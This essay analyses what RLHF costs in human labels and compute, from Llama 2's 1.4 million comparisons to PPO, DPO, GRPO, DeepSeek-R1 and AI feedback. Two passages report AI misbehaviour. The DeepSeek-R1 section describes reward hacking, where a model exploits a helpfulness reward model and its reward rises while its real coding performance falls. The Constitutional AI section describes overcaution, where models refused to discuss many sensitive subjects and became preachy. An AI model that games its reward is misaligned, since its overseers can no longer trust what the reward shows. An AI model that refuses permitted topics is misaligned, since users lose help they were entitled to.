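Llama 2 is a useful test of these estimates because Meta published an exact count. Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons, more than eight times as many as Anthropic's two public datasets on helpfulness and harmlessness combined. The conversations averaged 3.9 turns, where a turn is one message from the labeller and the model's reply.

Meta did not publish what it paid for Llama 2's comparison data. Lambert first estimated about $20 million, then lowered this to about $8 million in Interconnects' *Llama 2 follow-up* because he had confused prompts with turns. A labeller who has a four-turn conversation and chooses between two answers at each turn produces four comparisons from one task. Counting the full price of the task for each comparison makes the total about four times too high.

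The $20 million works out to $14.10 per comparison. If that was instead the price of a conversation of 3.9 turns, Meta paid for about 364,000 conversations, or $5.1 million in total. Lambert's corrected figure is higher than this, and in his original post he describes the mistake as only a factor of two. In February 2024 he gave a range of $6 million to $10 million.

| Total for 1,418,091 comparisons | Price per comparison | Price per conversation |
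|---|---|---|
| $5.1 million (strict correction) | $3.62 | $14.10 |
| $6 million (low end of 2024 range) | $4.23 | $16.50 |
| $8 million (corrected estimate) | $5.64 | $22.00 |
| $10 million (high end of 2024 range) | $7.05 | $27.50 |
| $20 million (first estimate) | $14.10 | $55.00 |

The $5.64 figure is weaker evidence of what Meta paid than it looks, because Lambert had no access to Meta's invoices. He scaled up a small pilot contract at Hugging Face to Meta's volume, so dividing his total by Meta's count mostly recovers the pilot's price. The figure is most useful as a guide to what vendors charged in mid-2023. Meta may have negotiated a volume discount, or paid more for the extra information it asked labellers to record.

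The figure also leaves out anything Meta bought but didn't report. If the 1.4 million comparisons were the usable 80% of a larger purchase, Meta would have paid $10 million at the same price per comparison.

Still, the price is plausible for the work involved. After 50% overhead, $3.76 is left for wages, which pays for seven and a half minutes at $30 an hour or 15 minutes at $15. In that time the labeller wrote a prompt, read two answers averaging 234 tokens each (about 350 words total), kept track of the conversation so far, chose an answer according to Meta's guidelines and rated how much better it was. For safety data, labellers had to think of prompts that might provoke a harmful answer and mark which answers were safe.

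Interconnects also says that Meta used a consensus of three votes per pair, which would mean that $5.64 paid for three judgments at $1.88 each. *Llama 2* describes a single annotator who writes the prompt and chooses between the responses, so one judgment per comparison seems more likely.

Lambert counts 14 stages in Meta's data collection. If the comparisons were spread evenly, each stage included about 101,000 and cost $571,000 at his corrected price. Meta was therefore buying the equivalent of Lambert's entire small contract with each weekly batch. It set aside 1,000 comparisons from every batch, worth about $5,600, to test its reward models.

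The demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning probably cost much less. Meta stopped after collecting 27,540. Even if each took half an hour to write, at $30 an hour plus 50% overhead, they would have cost about $620,000. Meta's researchers had compared 180 human-written answers with the model's and found the model's often just as good, so they moved more of the labelling effort to preference comparisons. Interconnects reports that Thomas Scialom, who led post-training for Llama, later said he would spend "100%" of his data budget on preferences and RLHF rather than written instructions.

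### Why list prices are so much lower

Published prices for simple annotation are far below $5.64. Lee and colleagues, for example, used a list price to estimate that a human comparison of two summaries costs $0.67. At $30 an hour plus 50% overhead, that pays for 54 seconds of work.

The two prices cover different work. A list price typically covers reading a short existing text and picking an option. Meta's labellers had to create the text they judged by talking to a model, and each choice affected the rest of the conversation. They also needed training in long guidelines that changed as the model improved. The vendor had to keep the same kind of people available for months and adjust their work each week.

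The buyer also has to check the data it receives, which has become harder because a labeller can paste the task into a chatbot and submit its answer, and the vendor may not notice. Interconnects warns that buyers can no longer be sure that "human" data doesn't come partly or entirely from a language model. A buyer who receives such data has paid human wages for something it could have generated itself.

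### From crowd workers to experts

In the early years of data labelling, a vendor could hire almost anyone who was careful. Chirag Mahapatra, a vice-president at Mercor, which recruits professionals for AI training work, recalls jobs such as sorting spam and marking stop signs in photographs for self-driving cars. Later, labellers chose the better of two chatbot answers. Mercor now hires people with doctorates from MIT and Harvard, and mathematics olympiad medallists, to write solutions and set marking criteria.

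The shift towards specialist labelers was well under way by 2023. Russell Kaplan of Scale AI told Latent Space that his company had about 350,000 people worldwide working on data, but that much of its growth was in specialists such as programmers, accountants and lawyers. Lambert said in the same episode that vendors had very few people who knew a lot about code, and suggested this might be one reason Llama 2 was weak at programming.

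Expert labels cost more because experts can earn more elsewhere and their tasks take longer. At the $46.88 per comparison calculated earlier, 100,000 usable comparisons cost about $4.7 million, and the $500,000 contract buys fewer than 11,000. To find specialists, vendors have also recruited more in the United States and other Western countries, where wages are higher.

Pay varies a lot between platforms, even for similar work. The Turkish news site bianet reports that the Russian technology company Yandex pays its subject experts much less than Mercor or Scale's platform Outlier, but has a reputation for steadier work and better team leaders. Steadier work can make up for a lower rate, because workers' earnings depend on their hours as well as their hourly pay.

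### Rubrics, recordings and environments

A labeller's comparison of two answers applies only to those answers. An expert can do more lasting work by describing a task and writing a rubric, which is a list of criteria for marking any attempt at it. For a task such as arranging a business trip, the rubric might cover whether the model emailed the right person, attached the right file and avoided calendar clashes.

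Vendors' total revenues are easier to find than their prices for such work. ddkang's *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* uses revenues to estimate the size of the market, but they don't show what one rubric costs. Some of the few public prices come from *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on China's data companies from the business site Huxiu (虎嗅网). People in the industry told its reporters that a single record of a user's behaviour can fetch 1,000 to 3,000 yuan ($140 to $430 at roughly 7 yuan to the dollar), and that a work task with every step recorded can sell for about 10,000 yuan ($1,400).

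At those prices, 10,000 behaviour records cost $1.4 million to $4.3 million. One team told the reporters that 10,000 to 100,000 good examples were enough to make a model fairly strong in some specialised fields. For a single field, 100,000 examples would cost up to $43 million.

Vendors base their quotes largely on what the experts normally earn and how long the work takes, so the formula still applies. If an expert earns $100 an hour and overhead adds 50%, each hour costs the buyer $150, and $1,400 buys a little over nine hours. Chinese professionals often earn less than $100 an hour, so the same price would buy more of their time.

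Some tasks need rubrics with 40 or 50 criteria, and a few need more than 100. If an expert spends five minutes on each criterion, a 50-criterion rubric costs $625 and a 100-criterion rubric costs $1,250, before anyone checks it. UniPat, a Chinese data company, built a test called ExpertEval from 3,213 cases in medicine, finance and law, with about 22 criteria each. On the same assumptions, writing those criteria would cost about $275 a case, or nearly $900,000 in total.

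Developers can reuse a rubric. If a language model applies a $1,250 rubric to 1,000 rollouts, the expert's share of the cost is $1.25 per rollout. The rubric also stays useful when the model being trained changes, unlike comparisons between old answers. It stops being useful once that model passes the task every time, because the model then has nothing left to learn from it.

Reinforcement-learning environments add software costs. An environment is a self-contained copy of a workplace system in which the model can act and make mistakes without affecting a real business. For the trip, the vendor needs working email, a calendar and a booking system. When the model sends a message, the rest of the system must respond. Everything must reset before the next attempt, and many copies must run at once without mixing up their data. Some vendors buy the old emails and records of bankrupt companies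 to make their environments realistic. One of them, Humanlaya, looks for companies that had about 100 employees at their peak.

Most of that expense is fixed, so the price of a task depends on how many tasks share the environment. Two engineers working for three months, at $400,000 a year each including overheads, cost $200,000. That adds $2,000 per task to the cost of the expert's time if the environment is used for 100 tasks, or $200 if it is used for 1,000. Vendors can also sell some environments and datasets to several developers, which they can't easily do with on-policy comparisons. A developer that wants exclusive use has to cover the whole cost.

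Faulty tasks can be worse than useless, since they may reward a model for the wrong behaviour. The buyer now has to estimate what share of tests is usable, instead of what share of comparisons. OpenAI examined 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming tasks, and found substantial flaws in 59.4% of them, even though specialists had already checked the set. The 138 were problems that models often failed, so the rate for the whole set was probably lower.

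Chinese developers have become more careful about buying data as a result. 虎嗅网 reports that they calculate the return on data purchases, train models with and without a dataset to see whether it helps, and blacklist vendors whose data turns out to be poor. This testing adds to the cost of buying labels, although developers record it under computing and staff.

### Pay and working conditions

Poor working conditions can make labels look cheaper than they are. A communications specialist whom bianet calls Victoria worked through a talent platform for a leading AI lab. Soon after she started, the client sharply cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for any that ran over, while the number of workers on the project tripled. She went from 20 paid hours a week to three hours in total over her last two weeks, and spent much of that time refreshing the screen, hoping for a task.

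Allowing less time per comparison lowers the price. In the original example, going from five minutes to three cuts the price of a usable comparison from $4.69 to $2.81 if quality holds. The usable share would have to fall from 80% to 48% to cancel out the saving, so a buyer who looks only at the rejection rate has a strong incentive to rush labelers. This calculation leaves out the hurried mistakes that pass the checks and go into the reward model.

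Unpaid waiting also keeps the price of labels down. Someone who earns $30 an hour but waits half an hour unpaid for every hour of paid work effectively earns $20 an hour. If vendors had to pay for the waiting at the same rate, the 100,000 comparisons in the example would cost $703,000 instead of $469,000. In the United States, Scale AI agreed in April 2026 to a $12.5 million settlement of claims that included unpaid time in queues, treating workers as contractors when they should have been employees, and psychological harm from disturbing material. Surge AI, another large vendor, faces claims of wage theft there.

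Unstable projects also waste the training workers have received. Victoria said that instructions and rubrics kept changing and that team leaders rarely answered questions, which makes it hard for workers to apply the same standard. She left after a little over two months. Another worker, Deniz, spent two years on a Yandex project before he and about 30 colleagues learned by email that it was over. When experienced workers leave, the next project has to pay to recruit and calibrate new ones.

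Security failures at vendors can interrupt the supply of labels. In 2026, a breach at Mercor exposed job interview recordings, facial data and computer screenshots that the company had collected by monitoring its workers. Workers filed several class actions, and Meta suspended its work with Mercor.

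## What the computing costs, step by step

Computing costs depend on the size of the model and the number of tokens it processes, rather than on labellers' time, as the cost of human labels does. A short multiplication therefore gives a reasonable estimate for each stage of RLHF.

### Two approximations

For every token a model reads, each of its parameters takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. A forward pass, in which the model reads or writes text without learning from it, therefore takes about:

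operations = 2 × parameters × tokens

Learning also requires a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust each parameter. It takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, because it has to calculate corrections for the signals that pass between the model's layers as well as for the parameters. Adding the two passes gives the usual estimate for training:

operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

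*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) uses this estimate to give different kinds of training equal compute budgets. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, the estimate is 3.15 × 10²³ operations, or 3,646 petaflop/s-days. OpenAI's figure is 3,640.

A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so the formulas should count only those. DeepSeek-V3, on which the Chinese company DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token, so it needs about a fifth of the compute per token that GPT-3 does. The formulas underestimate the compute for very long texts because they leave out the work of relating each token to all the earlier ones.

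### Supervised fine-tuning and the reward model

OpenAI's 12,725 examples for supervised fine-tuning averaged about 450 tokens each, including the prompt, and the model went through them 16 times. That makes 92 million tokens, which works out to 1.1 petaflop/s-days of compute for the 175-billion-parameter model, compared with the 4.9 that OpenAI reported.

The gap closes if every example counts as a full context window of 2,048 tokens, with padding in the empty space, which brings the estimate to 5.1. OpenAI probably processed the padding along with the text, or at least counted it. Developers can avoid most of this waste by packing texts of different lengths together, as DeepSeek does.

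Training the reward model took very little compute. If each of the 33,207 rankings covered six or seven answers, and each answer with its prompt took about 330 tokens, one pass through a 6-billion-parameter model takes 0.03 petaflop/s-days. With nine answers per ranking and full context windows, the total is 0.26. Generating the answers for labellers to rank took more compute than training on the rankings, about 0.3 petaflop/s-days if the largest model wrote them all.

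### One step of PPO

Reinforcement learning with PPO involves four models. Each step goes as follows:

1. The model in training writes an answer to each prompt in a batch.
2. The reward model reads each finished answer and scores it.
3. The reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model, reads the same answers. The gap between its probabilities and those of the model in training gives the distance penalty.
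4. The value model estimates, at each token, how much reward the answer will go on to earn. Comparing this estimate with the actual reward shows whether the answer turned out better or worse than expected.
5. The algorithm makes the better-than-expected choices more likely. It also updates the value model, so that its next estimates are closer.

OpenAI used batches of 512 rollouts, so its 256,000 rollouts made 500 steps.

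### Where InstructGPT's 60 petaflop/s-days went

OpenAI published the number of rollouts, the average prompt length (166 tokens) and the amount of pretraining text it mixed in, but not the average answer length, so the table uses two cases. In the first, a prompt and its answer take 300 tokens. In the second, they count as a full window, either because they fill it or because OpenAI counted the padding. Both cases treat the pretraining text as full windows, as the earlier estimate of 51 petaflop/s-days did.

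| Part of the run | Operations per token | Petaflop/s-days, 300-token rollouts | Petaflop/s-days, full windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing answers | 2 × 175 billion | 0.31 | 2.1 |
| Reward model | 2 × 6 billion | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Reference model | 2 × 175 billion | 0.31 | 2.1 |
| Value model (estimates and updates) | 8 × 6 billion | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| Updating the main model | 6 × 175 billion | 0.93 | 6.4 |
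| Pretraining text | 6 × 175 billion | 51 | 51 |
| Total | | 52.6 | 62 |

The full-window total is closer to OpenAI's 60. It is about 3% too high, as was the full-window estimate for supervised fine-tuning. This suggests that OpenAI counted padding in both figures, though a different way of counting the passes could produce a similar total.

In either case, the pretraining text accounts for 82 to 97% of the operations. Everything specific to RLHF took 1.6 to 11 petaflop/s-days, or 0.04 to 0.3% of the computing used to train GPT-3. The pretraining text protected benchmark scores, but *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that it made little difference to labellers' preferences. A developer who cared only about those preferences could have left it out and avoided more than four-fifths of the computing.

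### Why generation is slow

Writing the answers accounts for a small share of the operations in the table but a much larger share of the chips' time. A model writes one token at a time, and the chips have to read all its parameters from memory for each token.

A model the size of GPT-3, stored at two bytes per parameter, takes up 350 gigabytes. Eight Nvidia H100 chips can together read about 26.8 terabytes a second, so reading the whole model once takes 13 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token takes about 0.04 milliseconds, so when the chips generate a single answer at a time, they spend over 99% of their time waiting for data.

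Generating many answers at once is more efficient because the chips can read the parameters once per step for all of them. But the chips must also store data on every token so far in each answer. This data, called the key-value cache, takes about 4.7 megabytes per token for GPT-3's design, so an answer that fills the window needs 9.7 gigabytes. Eight chips have 640 gigabytes of memory, enough for the parameters and about 30 such answers. The chips also have to read the cache at every step, so even with 30 answers they do useful arithmetic only about 6% of the time, near the bottom of the 5 to 20% that Epoch AI assumes for reinforcement learning. Newer designs use smaller caches, which allows more answers at once.

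Scoring is faster because the reward and reference models can process all the tokens of a finished answer together, reading the parameters only once.

In the full-window case, excluding the pretraining text, writing answers accounts for 19% of the operations. If the chips run at 5% of their top speed when writing answers and at 25% for everything else, writing takes 55% of the chip time.

Answers also vary in length, so chips that finish early may sit idle until the longest answer is done. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, reduced this idle time by having some chips generate answers continuously while others updated the model. This reached similar final performance with less computing than the usual method of generating a batch of answers and then training on it.

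### Four models in memory

A model takes far more memory to train than to run. A common setup uses 2 bytes per parameter to run the model and 16 to train it: 2 for the parameter itself, 2 for the direction in which to adjust it, 4 for a more precise copy of the parameter and 8 for two running averages of past adjustments.

Under this setup, InstructGPT would have needed 2,800 gigabytes for the model in training, 350 for the reference model, 96 for the value model and 12 for the reward model. The total of about 3,260 gigabytes would fill 41 chips with 80 gigabytes each, not counting working space. If the reward and value models had also had 175 billion parameters, the total would have been 6,300 gigabytes, or 79 chips.

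One way around the problem is to load the models one at a time, as DeepSeek does, moving each out of the chips' memory when its part of the step is over. This requires fewer chips, but swapping the models takes time, and somebody has to write and maintain the software.

### What the cheaper methods remove

Developers can make RLHF cheaper in several ways, each of which removes a different part of the procedure. The table applies them to a model with 175 billion parameters (P). It leaves out the pretraining text and working memory.

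| Method | Operations per token | Memory (gigabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, all four models full-size | 20P | 6,300 |
| PPO, 6-billion-parameter reward and value models | 10.3P | 3,260 |
| GRPO, full-size reward model | 12P | 3,500 |
| DPO | 8P | 3,150 |
| PPO, small reward and value models, adapters | 8.3P | 460 |

**Small reward and value models** cut both the operations and the memory roughly in half. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that 6-billion-parameter reward models produced final models as strong as those from larger reward models, even though the larger ones could predict labellers' choices better. This seems to be a rare case of saving compute without reducing quality, although OpenAI describes the tests only briefly.

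**DPO.** Direct preference optimization trains the model on the comparisons themselves, without rollouts, a reward model or a value model. It relies on a mathematical result. For any reward and distance penalty, a formula gives the ideal model, and running the formula backwards gives the reward that a model implies:

implied reward = β × ln(model's probability of the answer ÷ reference model's probability)

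The full formula has one more term, which cancels out when two answers to the same prompt are compared because it is the same for both. DPO puts the implied rewards of answers A and B into the equation that links rewards to preferences, then adjusts the model until the preferred answers have higher implied rewards than the rejected ones.

Training on InstructGPT's rankings with DPO would take about 1.2 petaflop/s-days if each answer went through the models once, compared with 1.6 for PPO with short rollouts. The saving in chip time is larger, about 60% at the utilizations assumed earlier, because DPO skips the slow step of generating answers during training. DPO also removes much of the engineering work.

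However, the model learns only from answers already in the dataset, so old comparisons are a bigger problem. Meta dealt with this in Llama 3 by repeating the process over six rounds, with fresh answers from its best models each time. Meta still used a reward model, but only to select answers.

In Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, Timbers, who worked on Olmo 3, says DPO began to disappear from leading recipes around the time of DeepSeek-R1, though Olmo 3 still used it. The decline is weak evidence about DPO's quality, because developers changed their tasks, data and rewards at the same time.

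**GRPO.** Group relative policy optimization removes the value model. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the group's:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. DeepSeek argues that value models are usually about as large as the model being trained, and that they are bad at judging long reasoning because a model may later correct what it wrote at the start.

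With full-size models, GRPO cuts the operations per token by 40%, from 20P to 12P. It would have cut InstructGPT's by only about 3%, because its value model was already small.

DeepSeek compared PPO and GRPO on mathematics problems, using a model with 2.4 billion active parameters. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with a common default setting, but came close after careful tuning. Removing the value model therefore did no harm in this test and avoided the tuning runs, but one test on a small model in one subject is weak evidence about RLHF for open-ended writing.

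GRPO can also waste rollouts. If every answer in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that group. With 16 answers per problem, this happens to 85% of groups when the model solves a problem 1% of the time, and to 44% when it solves it 95% of the time. Developers therefore need problems that are neither too hard nor too easy for the model.

**Low-rank adapters.** The developer freezes the model and trains a small add-on beside each large table of parameters. A table with 12,288 rows and columns holds 151 million numbers. A rank-16 adapter represents the change to that table as the product of two thin tables, which together hold 393,000 numbers, or 0.26% as many.

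Training only an adapter on a frozen model mostly saves memory, which falls from 3,260 gigabytes to about 460, enough to fit on six chips instead of 41. The frozen parameters need only 2 bytes each, and switching the adapter off restores the reference model, so a second copy isn't needed. The number of operations falls by only about a fifth, because every token still passes through the whole frozen model and most of the backward pass remains.

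In *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) include the frozen model's share when they count the compute used for adapters. All their runs used adapters, so they can't show how much quality a developer loses by not training the full model.

Their experiments do help with another choice, between rewards that take little compute and rewards that take a lot. They trained models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems. For the 3-billion-parameter model, they compared simple rules with a 7-billion-parameter reward model that judged the steps of each solution. With the rules, scoring took almost no compute, and the runs with the highest training reward spent about 72% of their operations on updates. With the reward model, that share fell to about 44%, partly because scoring used some of the budget.

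Accuracy on 500 test problems was 71.4% with the expensive reward model and 70.8% with the simplest rule. The difference is three problems, too few to show that the reward model was worth its cost.

### Rewards that a program can check

Verifiable-reward RL replaces the reward model with an automatic check, which suits math problems and many programming tasks. It needs few or no comparisons, but people still have to write the problems, and more complicated tasks need the environments priced in the previous section.

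The rollouts are much longer than in RLHF because the model works through each problem before answering. Khatri and colleagues normally allowed up to 12,288 tokens for reasoning and 2,048 for the solution, with 16 attempts at each of 48 problems per step. With prompts included, each step can use up to 12.6 million tokens. At 300 tokens per rollout, InstructGPT's entire run comes to 77 million tokens, so six or seven of these steps could process as many. The longest runs in the study had more than 7,000 steps.

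DeepSeek applied the method behind R1-Zero, the first stage of its work on R1, to a model with 32 billion parameters. It allowed 16 attempts at each problem and up to 32,768 tokens per attempt, so a single problem could take about half a million tokens.

An automatic check also lets a developer train for longer, because it is harder to exploit than a reward model. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) shows a model exploiting a helpfulness reward model. Its reward kept rising over about 700 steps while its performance on programming problems fell. R1-Zero, which was trained with automatic checks, was still improving after thousands of steps, and its accuracy on the hardest level of one mathematics test rose from about 55% to 90%.

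Checks can have loopholes too, but a correct answer to a mathematics problem stays correct however long the model trains. Extra computing is therefore much more useful with such checks than in RLHF, where a developer may have to stop early or buy new comparisons.

### What DeepSeek-R1 cost

DeepSeek published an unusually clear account of its training costs. R1-Zero took 101,000 GPU-hours on H800 chips, creating data for supervised fine-tuning took 5,000, and training R1 took 41,000. At an assumed $2 an hour, the total of 147,000 GPU-hours cost $294,000.

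The $294,000 is the price of adding reasoning to a model that DeepSeek already had. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* puts the cost of that base model at about $6 million. The $294,000 also leaves out salaries and the earlier experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model, which ran on different chips.

Some of the money went to training that resembles RLHF, since DeepSeek used both reward models and automatic checks for R1, and the published table doesn't separate the two. R1-Zero is the cleaner example of RL with verifiable rewards, and it accounts for more than two-thirds of the hours.

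Khatri and colleagues put R1-Zero's reinforcement learning at 3.75% of its pretraining compute. They appear to have compared GPU-hours, since 100,000 is 3.75% of the 2.67 million used for pretraining. The full 147,000 GPU-hours come to 5.5%. At $2 per GPU-hour, pretraining would cost $5.3 million.

OpenAI's 1.8% for InstructGPT compares operations, so the two percentages need converting to the same unit before they can be compared. Pretraining DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 38,000 petaflop/s-days by the training formula. If the chips ran at 5 to 20% of their top speed during reinforcement learning, R1-Zero took 210 to 830 petaflop/s-days, or about 0.5 to 2.2% of pretraining. R1-Zero may therefore have used no larger a share of its base model's pretraining operations than InstructGPT did. R1-Zero used its operations to generate rollouts and learn from them, while InstructGPT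 used most of its operations on pretraining text.

### How far extra computing helps

Khatri and colleagues studied what developers gain by spending more on reinforcement learning. Their study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia GB200 chips, including 100,000 for its longest run. Even at $2 per GPU-hour, the general rate for the older H100, the study would have cost over $800,000, far more than DeepSeek's final runs cost.

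They measured the share of 1,000 unseen mathematics problems that a model solved and fitted this curve:

gain so far = maximum gain ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

Here C is the amount of compute used, C_mid is the amount that achieves half the maximum gain, and B controls how steeply performance rises. With B = 1, using C_mid gives 50% of the maximum gain, twice as much compute gives 67%, four times gives 80%, and eight times gives 89%. Successive doublings past C_mid add less and less.

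The curve made reliable predictions. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the longest run, and the rest of the run followed it closely. A developer can therefore stop an unpromising run early.

The maximum depends on the method, so a developer can't always make up for a poor method with more chips. Calculating the model's last layer at higher precision raised the estimated maximum from 52% of problems solved to 61%. Some methods that looked better on small budgets did worse on large ones, so a developer may need expensive trial runs to choose a method.

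A better starting model also reduces the compute needed. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, notes that a larger mixture-of-experts model in the study matched the 8-billion-parameter model with one-sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute.

Microsoft AI (2026) claims "long, log-linear performance improvement" from reinforcement learning on its MAI-Thinking-1 model, so each doubling of computing adds about the same amount. This needn't contradict the flattening curve, because the middle of such a curve is nearly straight when plotted against the logarithm of computing. The gains are still expensive, since each takes twice as much additional computing as the last.

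### Post-training's growing share

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) says that until around September 2024, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Developers then found ways to use much more compute to train models to reason.

Epoch AI argues that for GPT-5, OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model than GPT-4.5 because this brought better returns. In its hypothetical example, GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With the new post-training methods, a model that cost $20 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train could match its overall performance. Post-training's share of the total would rise from 1% to 9% only because pretraining cost less. Epoch AI doesn't estimate the actual share for GPT-5.

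Spending on reinforcement learning also rose. Khatri and colleagues cite a more than tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute between OpenAI's o1 and o3, and a similar increase between xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4. In June 2025, SemiAnalysis still described labs' spending on reinforcement learning as generally small compared with pretraining. Epoch AI cites an estimate that this kind of post-training could grow tenfold every four months. If it started at 1% of pretraining, it would match pretraining after eight months, so Epoch AI didn't expect such growth to last much beyond a year.

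Shared base models make the percentages harder to interpret. SemiAnalysis claims that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base, GPT-4o. If a base takes 100 units of compute to pretrain and three successive models add 10, 30 and 60 units of post-training, post-training makes up 9%, 23% and 38% of each model's total when the full base is counted every time. Across all three models it makes up half, because the developer pretrains the base only once.

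*Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a blog post by the consultancy Digital Applied, says the coding company Cursor disclosed that it spent more compute on reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model than had gone into pretraining the base model. The post also says Cursor scaled up reinforcement learning 20-fold on the same base. If both statements are right, reinforcement learning already used more than 5% as much compute as pretraining before the increase. But the evidence is second-hand and covers one specialised model, so it doesn't support the post's broader claim that post-training now exceeds pretraining at the leading labs.

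Another development could increase the share further. According to Interconnects, several developers in 2026 trained separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding, then trained one general model to imitate them. DeepSeek V4 used more than ten specialists. If ten specialists each took as much computing as R1-Zero, together they would need about a million GPU-hours, or 38% of what pretraining DeepSeek-V3 took. Training the general model would add to that.

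Research gives no clear answer on how large reinforcement learning's share of compute should become. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) finds that a small budget is better spent on pretraining and that reinforcement learning should get a larger share as the budget grows. In *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), the best share for reinforcement learning first rises and then falls, and pretraining always gets the largest share. The first result comes from experiments that included models of only 20 million parameters and the second from a simplified mathematical model, so a large developer can't use either to decide how to divide its budget.

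### The "under 2%" figure today

OpenAI's figure was accurate for InstructGPT, but it no longer describes post-training in general.

| Training | Kind | Compared with pretraining | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | SFT and RLHF | 1.8% | Operations |
| Most models until about 2024, per Epoch AI | All post-training | About 1% | Compute |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, per Khatri and colleagues | Verifiable-reward RL | 3.75% | GPU-hours |
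| DeepSeek-R1, all stages | Mostly verifiable-reward RL | 5.5% | GPU-hours |
| Composer 1.5, per Digital Applied | Reinforcement learning | Over 100% | Compute |

The higher figures mostly reflect training that makes models better at mathematics and programming, so they don't show that RLHF now takes a lot of computing. A developer might pay for this training even if it had no interest in human preferences. If RLHF still takes 2% as much computing as pretraining, and verifiable-reward RL takes 50%, post-training accounts for about a third of the final training run, but RLHF accounts for only 1.3%.

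RLHF also takes more compute when a model reasons at length before it answers, because its rollouts are longer, even if a reward model does the scoring. With 10,000 tokens per rollout instead of 300, InstructGPT's 256,000 rollouts would have taken about 54 petaflop/s-days instead of 1.6, excluding any pretraining text, and would have needed no extra human labels.

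## Replacing human labels with AI feedback and small datasets

Chips keep getting faster, but a labeller still needs minutes to compare two answers, so developers have looked for ways to buy fewer human comparisons. They can have a language model judge the answers, or they can skip comparisons and train on either a small set of excellent examples or a stronger model's outputs.

### How AI feedback works

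With AI feedback, a language model replaces the human labeller. It reads a prompt, two answers and written criteria, and picks the better answer. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) had Google's PaLM 2 model explain which answer was better, then measured how likely it was to write "1" or "2" as its choice. For example, probabilities of 60% and 40% became a label of 0.6 and 0.4, which also records how close the choice was.

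The order of the answers affects which one the model prefers. When the researchers swapped the two answers, the largest version of PaLM 2 chose the same position both times in 18% of cases, and the smallest did so in 56%. So they ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the results, which doubled the price. If the model scores an answer 0.8 when it comes first and 0.4 when it comes second, the label is 0.6.

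The AI labels train a reward model in the same way as human comparisons. Lee and colleagues also tried leaving out the reward model and having the language model judge score each rollout from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning. This keeps the labels from going out of date, because the judge always scores the current model's answers. Evaluators preferred the resulting summaries 60% of the time over those produced using a reward model trained on the same judge's labels. Correcting for length reduced this to 56%.

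The judge then has to run on every rollout, but this is affordable. Scoring all 256,000 of InstructGPT's rollouts would cost about $1,060, assuming 830 input tokens per rollout and a price of $5 per million tokens.

### Constitutional AI

Researchers first used AI feedback to train models to be harmless. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained Anthropic's models with 16 written principles instead of human judgments about harm.

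In the first stage, a helpful model answered prompts designed to provoke harmful behaviour. The researchers had it criticise its answer according to a randomly chosen principle and rewrite it, four times in a row. They fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each prompt, and a separate language model chose between them. Under one principle, it was to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".

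Anthropic still used a lot of human data. It trained the reward model on 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, so people supplied 43% of the total. The process also started with a helpful model that had been trained with ordinary RLHF. People wrote 42,496 of the prompts designed to provoke harmful responses and made another 18,409 comparisons to test the finished models.

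At the $4.69 per comparison worked out earlier, human labels for the whole training set would have cost about $1.49 million. Using AI labels for harmlessness, at six cents each, lowers the total to about $646,000. Nearly all of that is for helpfulness labels, so the total can't fall much further while humans still provide them.

AI feedback also makes it quicker to change what a model is trained to do. Anthropic's earlier labellers had rewarded evasive answers, so its models refused to discuss many sensitive subjects. Correcting this with human feedback would have required new labels. When the models trained with AI feedback became preachy after too much training, the researchers rewrote the principles, which seemed to help.

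Crowdworkers rated the new models as more harmless than those trained on human harmlessness labels. However, Anthropic had told these crowdworkers to prefer answers that explained a refusal over evasive ones, and it had collected the human training labels before adopting that rule. Some of the advantage may come from newer instructions rather than better judgment.

### Six cents against 67 cents

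Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label costs less than a tenth as much as a human one. Their average comparison used 830 tokens of input and 61 tokens of explanation. GPT-4 then cost $0.03 per 1,000 input tokens and $0.06 per 1,000 output tokens, and every comparison ran twice:

2 × (830 × $0.03 + 61 × $0.06) ÷ 1,000 = $0.057, or about $0.06

For the human price, they used the list price of Google Cloud's labelling service, about $0.11 per 50 words. A post and two summaries averaged 304 words:

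304 × $0.11 ÷ 50 = $0.67

For the 92,000 comparisons in OpenAI's summarization dataset, this comes to about $5,300 for AI labels and $62,000 for human ones.

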